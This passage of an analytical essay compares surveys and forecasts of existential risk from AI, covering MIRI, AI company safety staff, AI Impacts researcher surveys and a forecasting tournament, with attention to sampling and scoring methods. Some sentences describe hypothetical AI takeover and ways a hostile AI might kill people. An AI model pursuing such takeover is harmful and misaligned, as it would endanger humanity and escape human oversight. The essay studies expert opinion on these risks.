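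Whatever the cause, the medians of the two surveys differ by a factor of almost 4 in odds, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between groups that answered different surveys. Comparing MIRI with the other groups in Bensinger's poll is safer because everyone filled in the same form.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked respondents to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and to estimate the probability of several ways it could have come about. In one scenario, close to MIRI's traditional picture, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world. Its median probability was between 10% and 12.5%, no higher than for war or deliberate misuse. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to this scenario and two slower ones. In the slower scenarios, many AI systems gradually gain influence at people's expense or pursue goals that are easy to measure instead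 of what people care about.

Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their probability for the single-system takeover since their first year in the field. A 10% estimate from this group therefore includes a good deal of risk that MIRI's claim doesn't cover. If half of it is for misaligned AI, the part comparable to MIRI's claim is about 5%, though this figure is rough because it multiplies two medians.

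### The 2026 summit

A more recent survey suggests that many prominent people in the field are seriously worried. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security for leaders of work on existential risk. In February 2026, before the summit, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

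| Survey | Replies | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021, all | 44 | Future drastically worse because of misaligned AI | 30% | 40% |
| Bensinger, 2021, MIRI | 5 | Same | 70% | 80% |
| Bensinger, 2021, other named employers | 22 | Same | 26% | 28% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 34% |

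The attendees mostly agreed that powerful AI is coming soon. The median year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and nobody gave a year later than 2045. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timing account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. People who agree that AGI will probably exist by the mid-2030s can still differ by a factor of 19 in how likely they think disaster is, and most of that disagreement must be about what happens after someone builds it.

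The question didn't specify a cause, so the 25% isn't purely an estimate of AI risk. One respondent attributed most of their probability to the downstream effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Others would not count disempowerment if human values continued to shape the future. When asked where the field should put more effort, 73% chose the danger that a small group uses AI to seize lasting power. On average, respondents slightly favored devoting fewer resources to the risk of AI systems taking over on their own. That doesn't mean they considered such a takeover unlikely, because the question was about where additional resources would do the most good.

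One respondent put extinction alone below 10% while seeing a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who commented on the results, made a similar distinction in numbers. He put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that literal extinction would follow about a quarter of takeovers:

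0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

Someone can think an AI takeover within a decade is more than one-third likely and still put the chance of extinction at about 9%. Yudkowsky and Soares consider takeover and extinction almost equally likely because they expect a superintelligence that takes over to kill everyone. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive on average, which would still be the worst event in history.

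The survey's sharpest critic, a researcher, objected to its sample. He said the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of opinion around effective altruism and shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. He said they then recommended memos by some of the cluster's most central figures, polled the attendees, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

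An organiser accepted that the event selects for such views, as one would expect of a meeting about existential risk. But the organisers soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and this organiser thought many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The reply is fairly convincing about the memos but does little to answer the complaint about invitations.

The invitation list could have biased the result in either direction. People who consider AI harmless don't usually go to meetings on existential risk, so their absence raises the median. But another commenter listed MIRI's circle, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers as separate clusters. He argued that a representative event would have invited the strongest critics from each, including Yudkowsky from MIRI's circle. Leaving out people like Yudkowsky would lower the median.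 An attendee thought that about half of the clusters on the commenter's list had decent representation.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put his p(doom) at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). That is higher than the 99.5% given by MIRI's Yudkowsky.

### What safety staff at AI companies say

There appears to be no representative survey of safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most recent public statements by these staff followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and was not on a safety team.

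The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a follow-up he said that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

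Hubinger describes the state of alignment research much as MIRI does, but his public statements stop far short of near-certainty. His "more than 10%" is a minimum, consistent with a private estimate of 15% or 80%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, also gave a minimum, of at least 10%, and called it "ridiculously high", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Because these figures are minimums, they can't be averaged with survey answers, and the gap with MIRI may be much smaller than they suggest.

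Other staff gave no numbers. Several of their posts appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought that at the current pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Anna Wang, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June 2026, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

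The highest recent figure from anyone who has worked at these companies comes from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, who compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. He was one of 12 current and former employees featured in a video interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research. The series is the closest thing to a collection of staff views, but according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative because it approached people it knew, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are overrepresented. At the time of that report, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon.

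Two people with more authority over the companies have been about as worried. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include many outcomes besides extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board on September 9, 2026. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. Both statements are in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

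Christiano's condition and his prediction of lost control are very similar to those in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But his claim that "most people could die" is much weaker than their claim that everyone will. He may also be more hopeful that developers will improve alignment before they build superintelligence, although that isn't clear from the quoted statement.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter, the largest number of employees to take a public position. CBS News reports that they called on the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is weak evidence of anyone's p(doom), because a person who put the risk at 2% could sensibly sign it.

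### How employment could change the numbers

An employer can affect these figures by influencing who works there and what they are willing to say. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express more fear in private. He told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time" for humanity, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. It would not be surprising if he were right about the press, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and would find it awkward for employees to predict that their product will kill people.

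People can also lower their numbers without pressure from an employer. A respondent to the survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% when he expected respected colleagues to say 10%. He gave his real answer in the survey, but he had noticed himself giving lower probabilities than usual for the arrival of powerful AI when talking to people he thought would be put off by a high number.

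If this were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements. The evidence is mixed. Bensinger's anonymous poll gave higher results than most of about 15 earlier estimates collected by one researcher, but Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's anonymous survey had a median of only 10%.

Skeptics suspect the opposite bias, that companies talk up the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, thought some of the September messaging could be marketing ahead of the share sales. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Drake Thomas of Anthropic rejected the marketing theory, writing that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, though this is easy to write and no one can test it.

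Bensinger's poll is better evidence against the marketing theory. OpenAI's respondents gave a median of 26% in 2021, more than five years before the planned share sales, and the poll hid their names. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence also seems unlikely to be marketing. Anthropic planned to warn prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks", according to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, but this is weak evidence of what its staff believe, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose anything that might go wrong.

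Selection probably matters more than deliberate exaggeration. People who think AI is safe have little reason to join a safety team, and worried people may gather at particular companies. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One*. He says people at Anthropic understand the stakes well, while many at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed them. If he is right, Hubinger's "we" may describe Anthropic much better than the industry.

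Someone who shared Soares's high estimate would have an obvious reason not to work for a company building AI. Nanda says he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, says senior people at the labs see themselves as the good side and think matters would be worse if they stopped. Someone who believes this can hold a high estimate and keep the job. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI systems at Anthropic, says more senior employees tend to be more concerned. They may know more, or the people who worried most about AI may have joined earliest.

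Company safety staff can agree more closely than researchers as a whole if both the least and the most worried researchers work elsewhere. Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 95%, a median of 25%. The two least worried take ordinary engineering jobs, and the three most worried refuse to work for an AI developer. The five who join company safety teams have a median of 20%, close to that of the original ten, but their estimates range only from 10% to 40%. They broadly agree that the risk is serious but well short of certain, and none of them shares MIRI's view, even though no one has changed their mind or hidden what they thought.

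## What do machine-learning researchers say?

Most machine-learning researchers did not choose to work in AI safety, a field that exists because people worry about AI, so their estimates are a useful check on those given so far. The main source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

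For the 2023 wave, Grace's team wrote to every recent author at six leading venues whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people in all. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team tested the questions beforehand on people who thought aloud while answering. They paid respondents and sent many reminders.

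Each respondent saw one of the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. About half saw the general wording about "future AI advances", about a quarter saw the one about human inability to control AI, and the rest saw the general wording with a limit of 100 years. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the answers is probably due to the wording.

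Nearly everyone also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, giving a probability for each of five outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

### The 2023 answers

For the general wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, based on 1,321 answers. The median was also 5% for the version about the next 100 years, but 10% for the version about losing control.

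A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than one caused by AI advances in general, because the second category includes the first. Respondents may have given higher answers about losing control because a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. But the doubled median exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their answers. Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. The 51.4% must come from the version about losing control, since no other version had a median of 10%.

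The median for the "extremely bad" outcome was again 5%, even though respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Doubts about whether anyone will build such machines therefore can't explain why most researchers' estimates are so far below MIRI's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same median for this outcome among 2016 respondents, years before ChatGPT was released.

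Some researchers are much more worried than others, which is why the mean answer to the general wording (16.2%) is well above the median (5%). Half of them answered 5% or less, contributing at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

### The 2024 answers

AI Impacts ran the next wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed the remaining 1,580. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the extinction results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

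For the question's general wording, the median answer rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Researchers gave 1,489 answers across the three wordings, with a mean of 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Researchers became more concerned over the year, but by much less than the doubling of their median estimate of the danger suggests. The mean rose by only about 2 points, and the median only just reached 10%, with 51% of respondents at or above that figure.

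Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for this wave. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. At most, the lower three quarters could have contributed this much to the mean:

0.25 × (1% + 10% + 25%) = 9%

The remaining 9.2 points must have come from the top quarter, so the answers in that quarter averaged at least 37%. If the answers in each lower quarter averaged about the midpoint of their range, the top quarter averaged nearly 50%.

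The same figures imply that no more than about 14% of respondents could share the near-certainty of MIRI's leaders, taken here as an answer of 90% or higher. If everyone gave the lowest answer their quarter allows (0%, 1%, 10% or 25%), the mean would be 9%, which is 9.2 points below the actual mean. Every 1% of respondents who answered 90% instead of 25% would add 0.65 points, so about 14% would make up the difference. The real share is probably well below that, because it is very unlikely that everyone else gave the lowest possible answer.

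MIRI's staff cite these surveys. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His description leaves out disempowerment, so it overstates the probability that the median researcher gives to everyone dying.

The answers were also more than 18 months old on publication, and AI had changed a lot since. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative, while 48.5% expected it to be fairly or very good. In the same poll, 30.4% thought it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, and a "major risk" could mean almost any probability,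 so the poll can't show whether the median has moved from 10%.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have given different answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because of his opinions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

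Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not take part in the AI Impacts survey because she rarely answers emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to make their views known. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event responded to a slightly altered version of the general wording. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the machine-learning researchers, and the median was between 40% and 60%.

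Grace doubts that anything similar happened to her survey, because few people knew in advance that it would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and extinction first appears on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the subject had put off unworried researchers, more of them should have left when they reached it.

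She accepts that safety researchers are probably overrepresented, but thinks there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

Respondents who had barely considered the subject probably did not take the survey to raise the alarm, so their answers are good evidence that activists did not produce the median. Activists could have affected the mean more, since forty of them answering 95% would account for almost 3 percentage points of the 16.2% mean on the general wording of the question.

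None of this shows what the other 85% think, and not all the known imbalances push estimates up. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to reply, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. According to Portfolio, the survey team thought the 2024 wave had probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues.

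### Do the questions or the funding push answers up?

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey in 2023 and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Dietterich disliked being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. His complaint applies to the question about long-run outcomes but not to the three direct questions, which don't include that assumption and produced similar medians.

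Grace's main defence is that similar answers to differently worded questions suggest a stable opinion. She also says that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation, before they saw any mention of extinction. But all the versions mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show how either feature affects the answers. In the experiment with college graduates, estimates fell sharply after participants saw examples of unlikely events expressed as odds, which suggests that the answer format could matter far more than the differences AI Impacts tested. Wording affects researchers' answers too. In 2023 they expected machines to be able to do every task about 70 years before they could do every job.

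Dietterich also doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis before answering, and Grace largely agrees. She calls the answers rough guesses that can justify investigating the risk properly, and says they at least disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both are associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replies that funding for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She also spends much of the funding, about $100,000, on paying respondents $50 each to make the sample less biased. She told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the case for extinction risk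 from AI.

The funding may well help explain why AI Impacts asks about extinction at all, but it is a poor explanation for the answers of more than a thousand researchers, most of whom had no connection with the funders. The funders' interests could still have affected the results by influencing the wording, so the lack of a test of the answer format matters more than who paid.

### What worries researchers most?

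A survey at University College London gives a very different impression. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes from these answers that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction.

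| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk is the top worry of 3% of researchers, and including answers about alignment and disempowerment brings the total to about 8%. The usual summary cites only the 3%, which slightly understates concern about losing control. Some of these added answers may concern smaller failures, such as a badly designed system making important decisions.

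AI Impacts considers its own methods better. Grace puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and notes that the UCL team chose whom to invite and excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. These criticisms are fair, but the two sets of results don't contradict each other, so there is no need to choose between them.

A researcher could put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI at 10% and still say that misinformation worries her most, because she is certain that AI is already spreading it and it affects people she knows. Both answers would be honest, but readers who saw only the 10% would think she was frightened of extinction, while readers who saw only her main worry might think she had never considered it.

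AI Impacts' own respondents gave much the same answers. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Respondents also split evenly on the pace of AI development, with 34% preferring faster progress and 34% slower.

Yet a 10% chance of losing everything ought to outweigh almost any harm from fake news, so if researchers take the risk that seriously, it is surprising that so few mention it unprompted. The most likely explanation is that many respondents give a figure when asked but rarely think about the risk otherwise. The UCL answers are a good reason to treat the AI Impacts medians as lightly held opinions, though they don't show that researchers consider the risk negligible.

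The UCL responses are further evidence that few researchers agree with MIRI. Someone who was 90% sure that AI would kill everyone would be unlikely to name bias or privacy as their main worry. About 8% of the respondents named a concern close to MIRI's, which is consistent with the upper limit of 14% from the 2024 quartiles.

### How far the typical researcher is from MIRI

In 2023, 68.3% of machine-learning researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

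Measured by odds, the typical researcher is about as far from the superforecasters as from Soares. The 2024 median of 10% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9, about 29 times the odds at the superforecasters' 0.38% and about one-thirtieth of the odds at Soares's 77%. Some of the gap with the superforecasters comes from their narrower question, which covered only extinction by 2100.

Machine-learning researchers also disagree widely with each other. A quarter of them answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 25% or more. The odds at those two figures differ by a factor of 33, slightly more than the difference between the median researcher's odds and Soares's.

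## What happened when superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other?

Superforecasters and specialists in the XPT mostly kept their original views on AI after spending four months of 2022 explaining their forecasts to each other, even though FRI offered money for changing minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine to produce good predictions that both sides accepted. Surveys don't include this kind of exchange, so a machine-learning researcher who answers 5% in one may never have heard a good case for any other number.

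### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reverses these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate, and 15 who study long-run risks to humanity in general. FRI looked for them at research organisations, universities and companies, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and picked the most qualified of the hundreds who expressed interest.

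Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. FRI later brought the two groups together. Towards the end, the teams summarised their arguments and read other teams' summaries. Participants could change their forecasts until 31 October.

FRI asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. For questions that resolve by 2030, it rewarded accuracy with a fairly standard scoring rule. It also gave prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and described the experience in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, paid little attention to the rewards for influencing others.

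### How to score a forecast about 2100

FRI could not wait until 2100 to pay participants, and could not pay anyone if humanity went extinct. Tetlock and colleagues (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. They proposed also scoring people on how well they predict each other's judgments, a method they call reciprocal scoring. In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts on the long-range questions and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

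Suppose two forecasters, Dana and Evan, try to predict the final medians for extinction through AI by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Dana believes the risk is 20%, but she predicts medians of 0.5% and 4%. Evan believes it is 0.4%, but he predicts 5% and 10%. If the score is simply the distance from each median, Dana misses by 0.12 and 1 percentage points and Evan by 4.62 and 7. Dana wins easily because she knows what other people think, even though hardly anyone shares her opinion.

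Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group that faced neither kind of scoring. A plausible reason is that someone who expects other forecasters to be honest and well informed can best predict their answers by working out the truth. But researchers can run this experiment only on questions whose answers they can check, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for 2100. The reason also applies less well to the XPT, where participants predicted superforecasters' and experts' answers separately, because Dana can do well by knowing that superforecasters tend to be skeptical, without learning anything about AI.

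On Hadshar's account, participants could score well without adjusting their own forecasts. McCluskey instead thought FRI would compare his forecast with the median forecast of participants he had not dealt with. Anyone who shared his understanding had a reason to move toward the crowd and to avoid relying on evidence that is hard to put into words, although he thought the incentives were weak enough that many people may have ignored them.

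### What the two groups predicted

FRI defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. A future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI counts as neither.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
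| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the AI experts' odds are about 6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 8 times for extinction.

Unlike the AI experts' 3%, the 6% in FRI's announcement is the median for extinction from any cause among specialists in all the tournament's subjects.

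The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, but only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Both groups also expected most AI catastrophes to stop well short of extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction was about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25%, though dividing medians gives only a rough estimate. On this point, even the typical AI expert in the tournament was far from Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect no survivors.

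Opinions varied widely within each group. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's forecasts. The five AI experts in their group's top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, so at least three AI experts were less worried than the typical superforecaster. At least half of all the AI experts answered 3% or more. The odds at 3% are about 13 times those at 0.24%, a larger difference than the one between the two groups' medians. The 16 superforecasters in their group's top fifth had a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

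These results are a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who understand others' opinions also tend to be right about the future. A simpler explanation is that many people assume others think roughly as they do. When most participants give low estimates, anyone who gives a high one and makes that assumption will predict the others badly, even if the high estimate is correct. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

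The simpler explanation doesn't account for everything. If people were only projecting their own views, the best scorers should have estimates close to the medians they were predicting, somewhere between 0.38% and 3%. Both sets of top scorers were below that range. But a direct check gives no support to either side, because FRI later found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, as it reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

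### What they argued about

The main disagreements about AI in the teams' written summaries were over whether sufficiently powerful systems will exist this century and whether they could kill so many people.

Skeptics thought that powerful AI would require new breakthroughs, and that enthusiasts had predicted it too early before. McCluskey writes that people who followed AI through news headlines saw a field that had been overhyped for 75 years and always seemed to be about 30 years from its goal. He believed the industry had recently become underhyped, but in 2022 he could articulate little evidence for this, and he never got the skeptics to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The other side pointed to recent progress that was faster than experts had predicted, and to language models that had learned skills nobody had programmed, such as simple arithmetic.

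Skeptics relied heavily on the threshold of 5,000 survivors when they argued that an AI was unlikely to kill enough people to cause extinction. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact. Another compared such people to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to hunt them down because they pose no threat to it. Skeptics also expected the armed forces of several countries to attack a hostile AI while it was still gathering resources.

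More worried participants replied that an AI might use engineered pathogens or technologies nobody has thought of yet. It might also kill people without meaning to. One team imagined a system that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal corroding. Remote tribes would not survive that, so the argument about raccoons applies only to an AI that has to kill people one group at a time.

The difficulty of killing the last few thousand people can't explain much of the gap between the groups. Their odds still differ by a factor of 6 for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, where that difficulty is irrelevant. The other doubts, about whether AI will become powerful enough and whether people could fight back, apply to both extinction and the smaller disaster, and probably matter more.

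According to one team's summary, two members argued against giving much weight to the current views of MIRI's Yudkowsky because he "makes unsubstantiated claims" and had made incorrect predictions before.

### Who changed their minds?

Few people changed their minds, according to FRI, even among the most active participants. McCluskey reads the results as showing that AI experts and superforecasters moved somewhat closer on AI risk during the persuasion stages, while superforecasters became generally more skeptical. If both are true, the AI experts must have lowered their estimates more than the superforecasters did. Experts on existential risk in general showed no clear pattern.

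The superforecasters became less worried after months of contact with more worried people. The AI experts also became less worried. The superforecasters' arguments may have persuaded them, but since both groups moved in the same direction, thinking harder about the question could also explain the change.

An expert who commented on McCluskey's account recalled persuading "quite a few people" to raise their estimates, by mentioning considerations they had missed and clearing up misreadings of the questions, but said this had little effect overall. On another subject, McCluskey himself raised his estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes unrelated to humans from 0.01% to 2%, after someone suggested that an alien invasion would count. His case suggests that participants could change their estimates a lot when an argument was new to them, but many of the others probably already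 knew the usual arguments about AI.

The groups did converge on one question about AI, the computing cost of the largest AI experiment. The AI experts' forecast fell from $10 billion to $180 million, close to what the skeptics expected. This may not have made them more accurate. McCluskey pointed out soon after the tournament that one estimate already put the cost of a forthcoming Anthropic model at up to $150 million, while the skeptics expected $100 million in 2030.

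Many experts also left early. A reader of FRI's announcement cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. At that rate, only about 39 of the 80 experts finished, but McCluskey counts 71 experts who gave forecasts for AI extinction. If both figures are right, at least 32 of those 71 left before the end, some perhaps before debating any superforecasters. Including their forecasts makes the experts as a whole look harder to persuade than they were.

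### Do the results show people defending what they already believed?

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal paper on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider the lack of movement puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, people who use Bayes' rule to revise their probabilities when they get new evidence. Such people would treat each other's estimates as evidence. If an intelligent person who knows the subject says 3% and you say 0.38%, that person may know something you don't. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfect Bayesians who start from the same prior probabilities can't keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge between them.

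Karger and colleagues find the result less puzzling if participants sought evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they were less likely to face an embarrassing correction. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

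The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence for this explanation, because someone who sincerely accepts MIRI's argument would show the same pattern. MIRI thinks AI systems may seem manageable until they become capable enough to take over, so that person could agree with a skeptic about the next three years and still expect a disaster by 2100. FRI found surprisingly high agreement between the most and least concerned participants on 45 shorter-run questions, but one would expect this if they disagreed only about what happens once AI becomes much more powerful.

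Whether a group's forecasts grow more extreme over longer time horizons also depends on how one measures extremeness. On AI extinction, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 points for 2100, but the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and only about 8 times for 2100. These medians cover all the AI experts, who may differ from the strong proponents in the paper.

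The overestimates are better evidence because FRI could check them against what other participants said. People who wrongly expect others to share their alarm have misjudged the people they are trying to persuade. They may have projected their own views onto others or spent most of their time with people who were just as worried, but neither would show that they were wrong about AI.

Both findings concern only one side of the argument, although skeptics can also look for confirmation of their views. The superforecasters became more skeptical while reading arguments for greater concern. One would expect this whether they were looking for confirmation or had examined the arguments fairly and found them weak. Whether an estimate seems "extreme" also depends partly on who took part. Superforecasters made up 55% of those who gave forecasts of AI extinction, so a high estimate would stand out more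 than in a tournament of safety researchers.

### Different starting assumptions

Bayesians who start with different probabilities don't have to converge when they see the same evidence. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% and an AI expert at 3% both learn something they agree is twice as likely if humanity is headed for extinction as if it isn't. Each doubles their odds, which moves the superforecaster to about 0.76% and the expert to about 5.8%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, and the expert's odds are still about 8 times the superforecaster's. Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that people start with the same probabilities.

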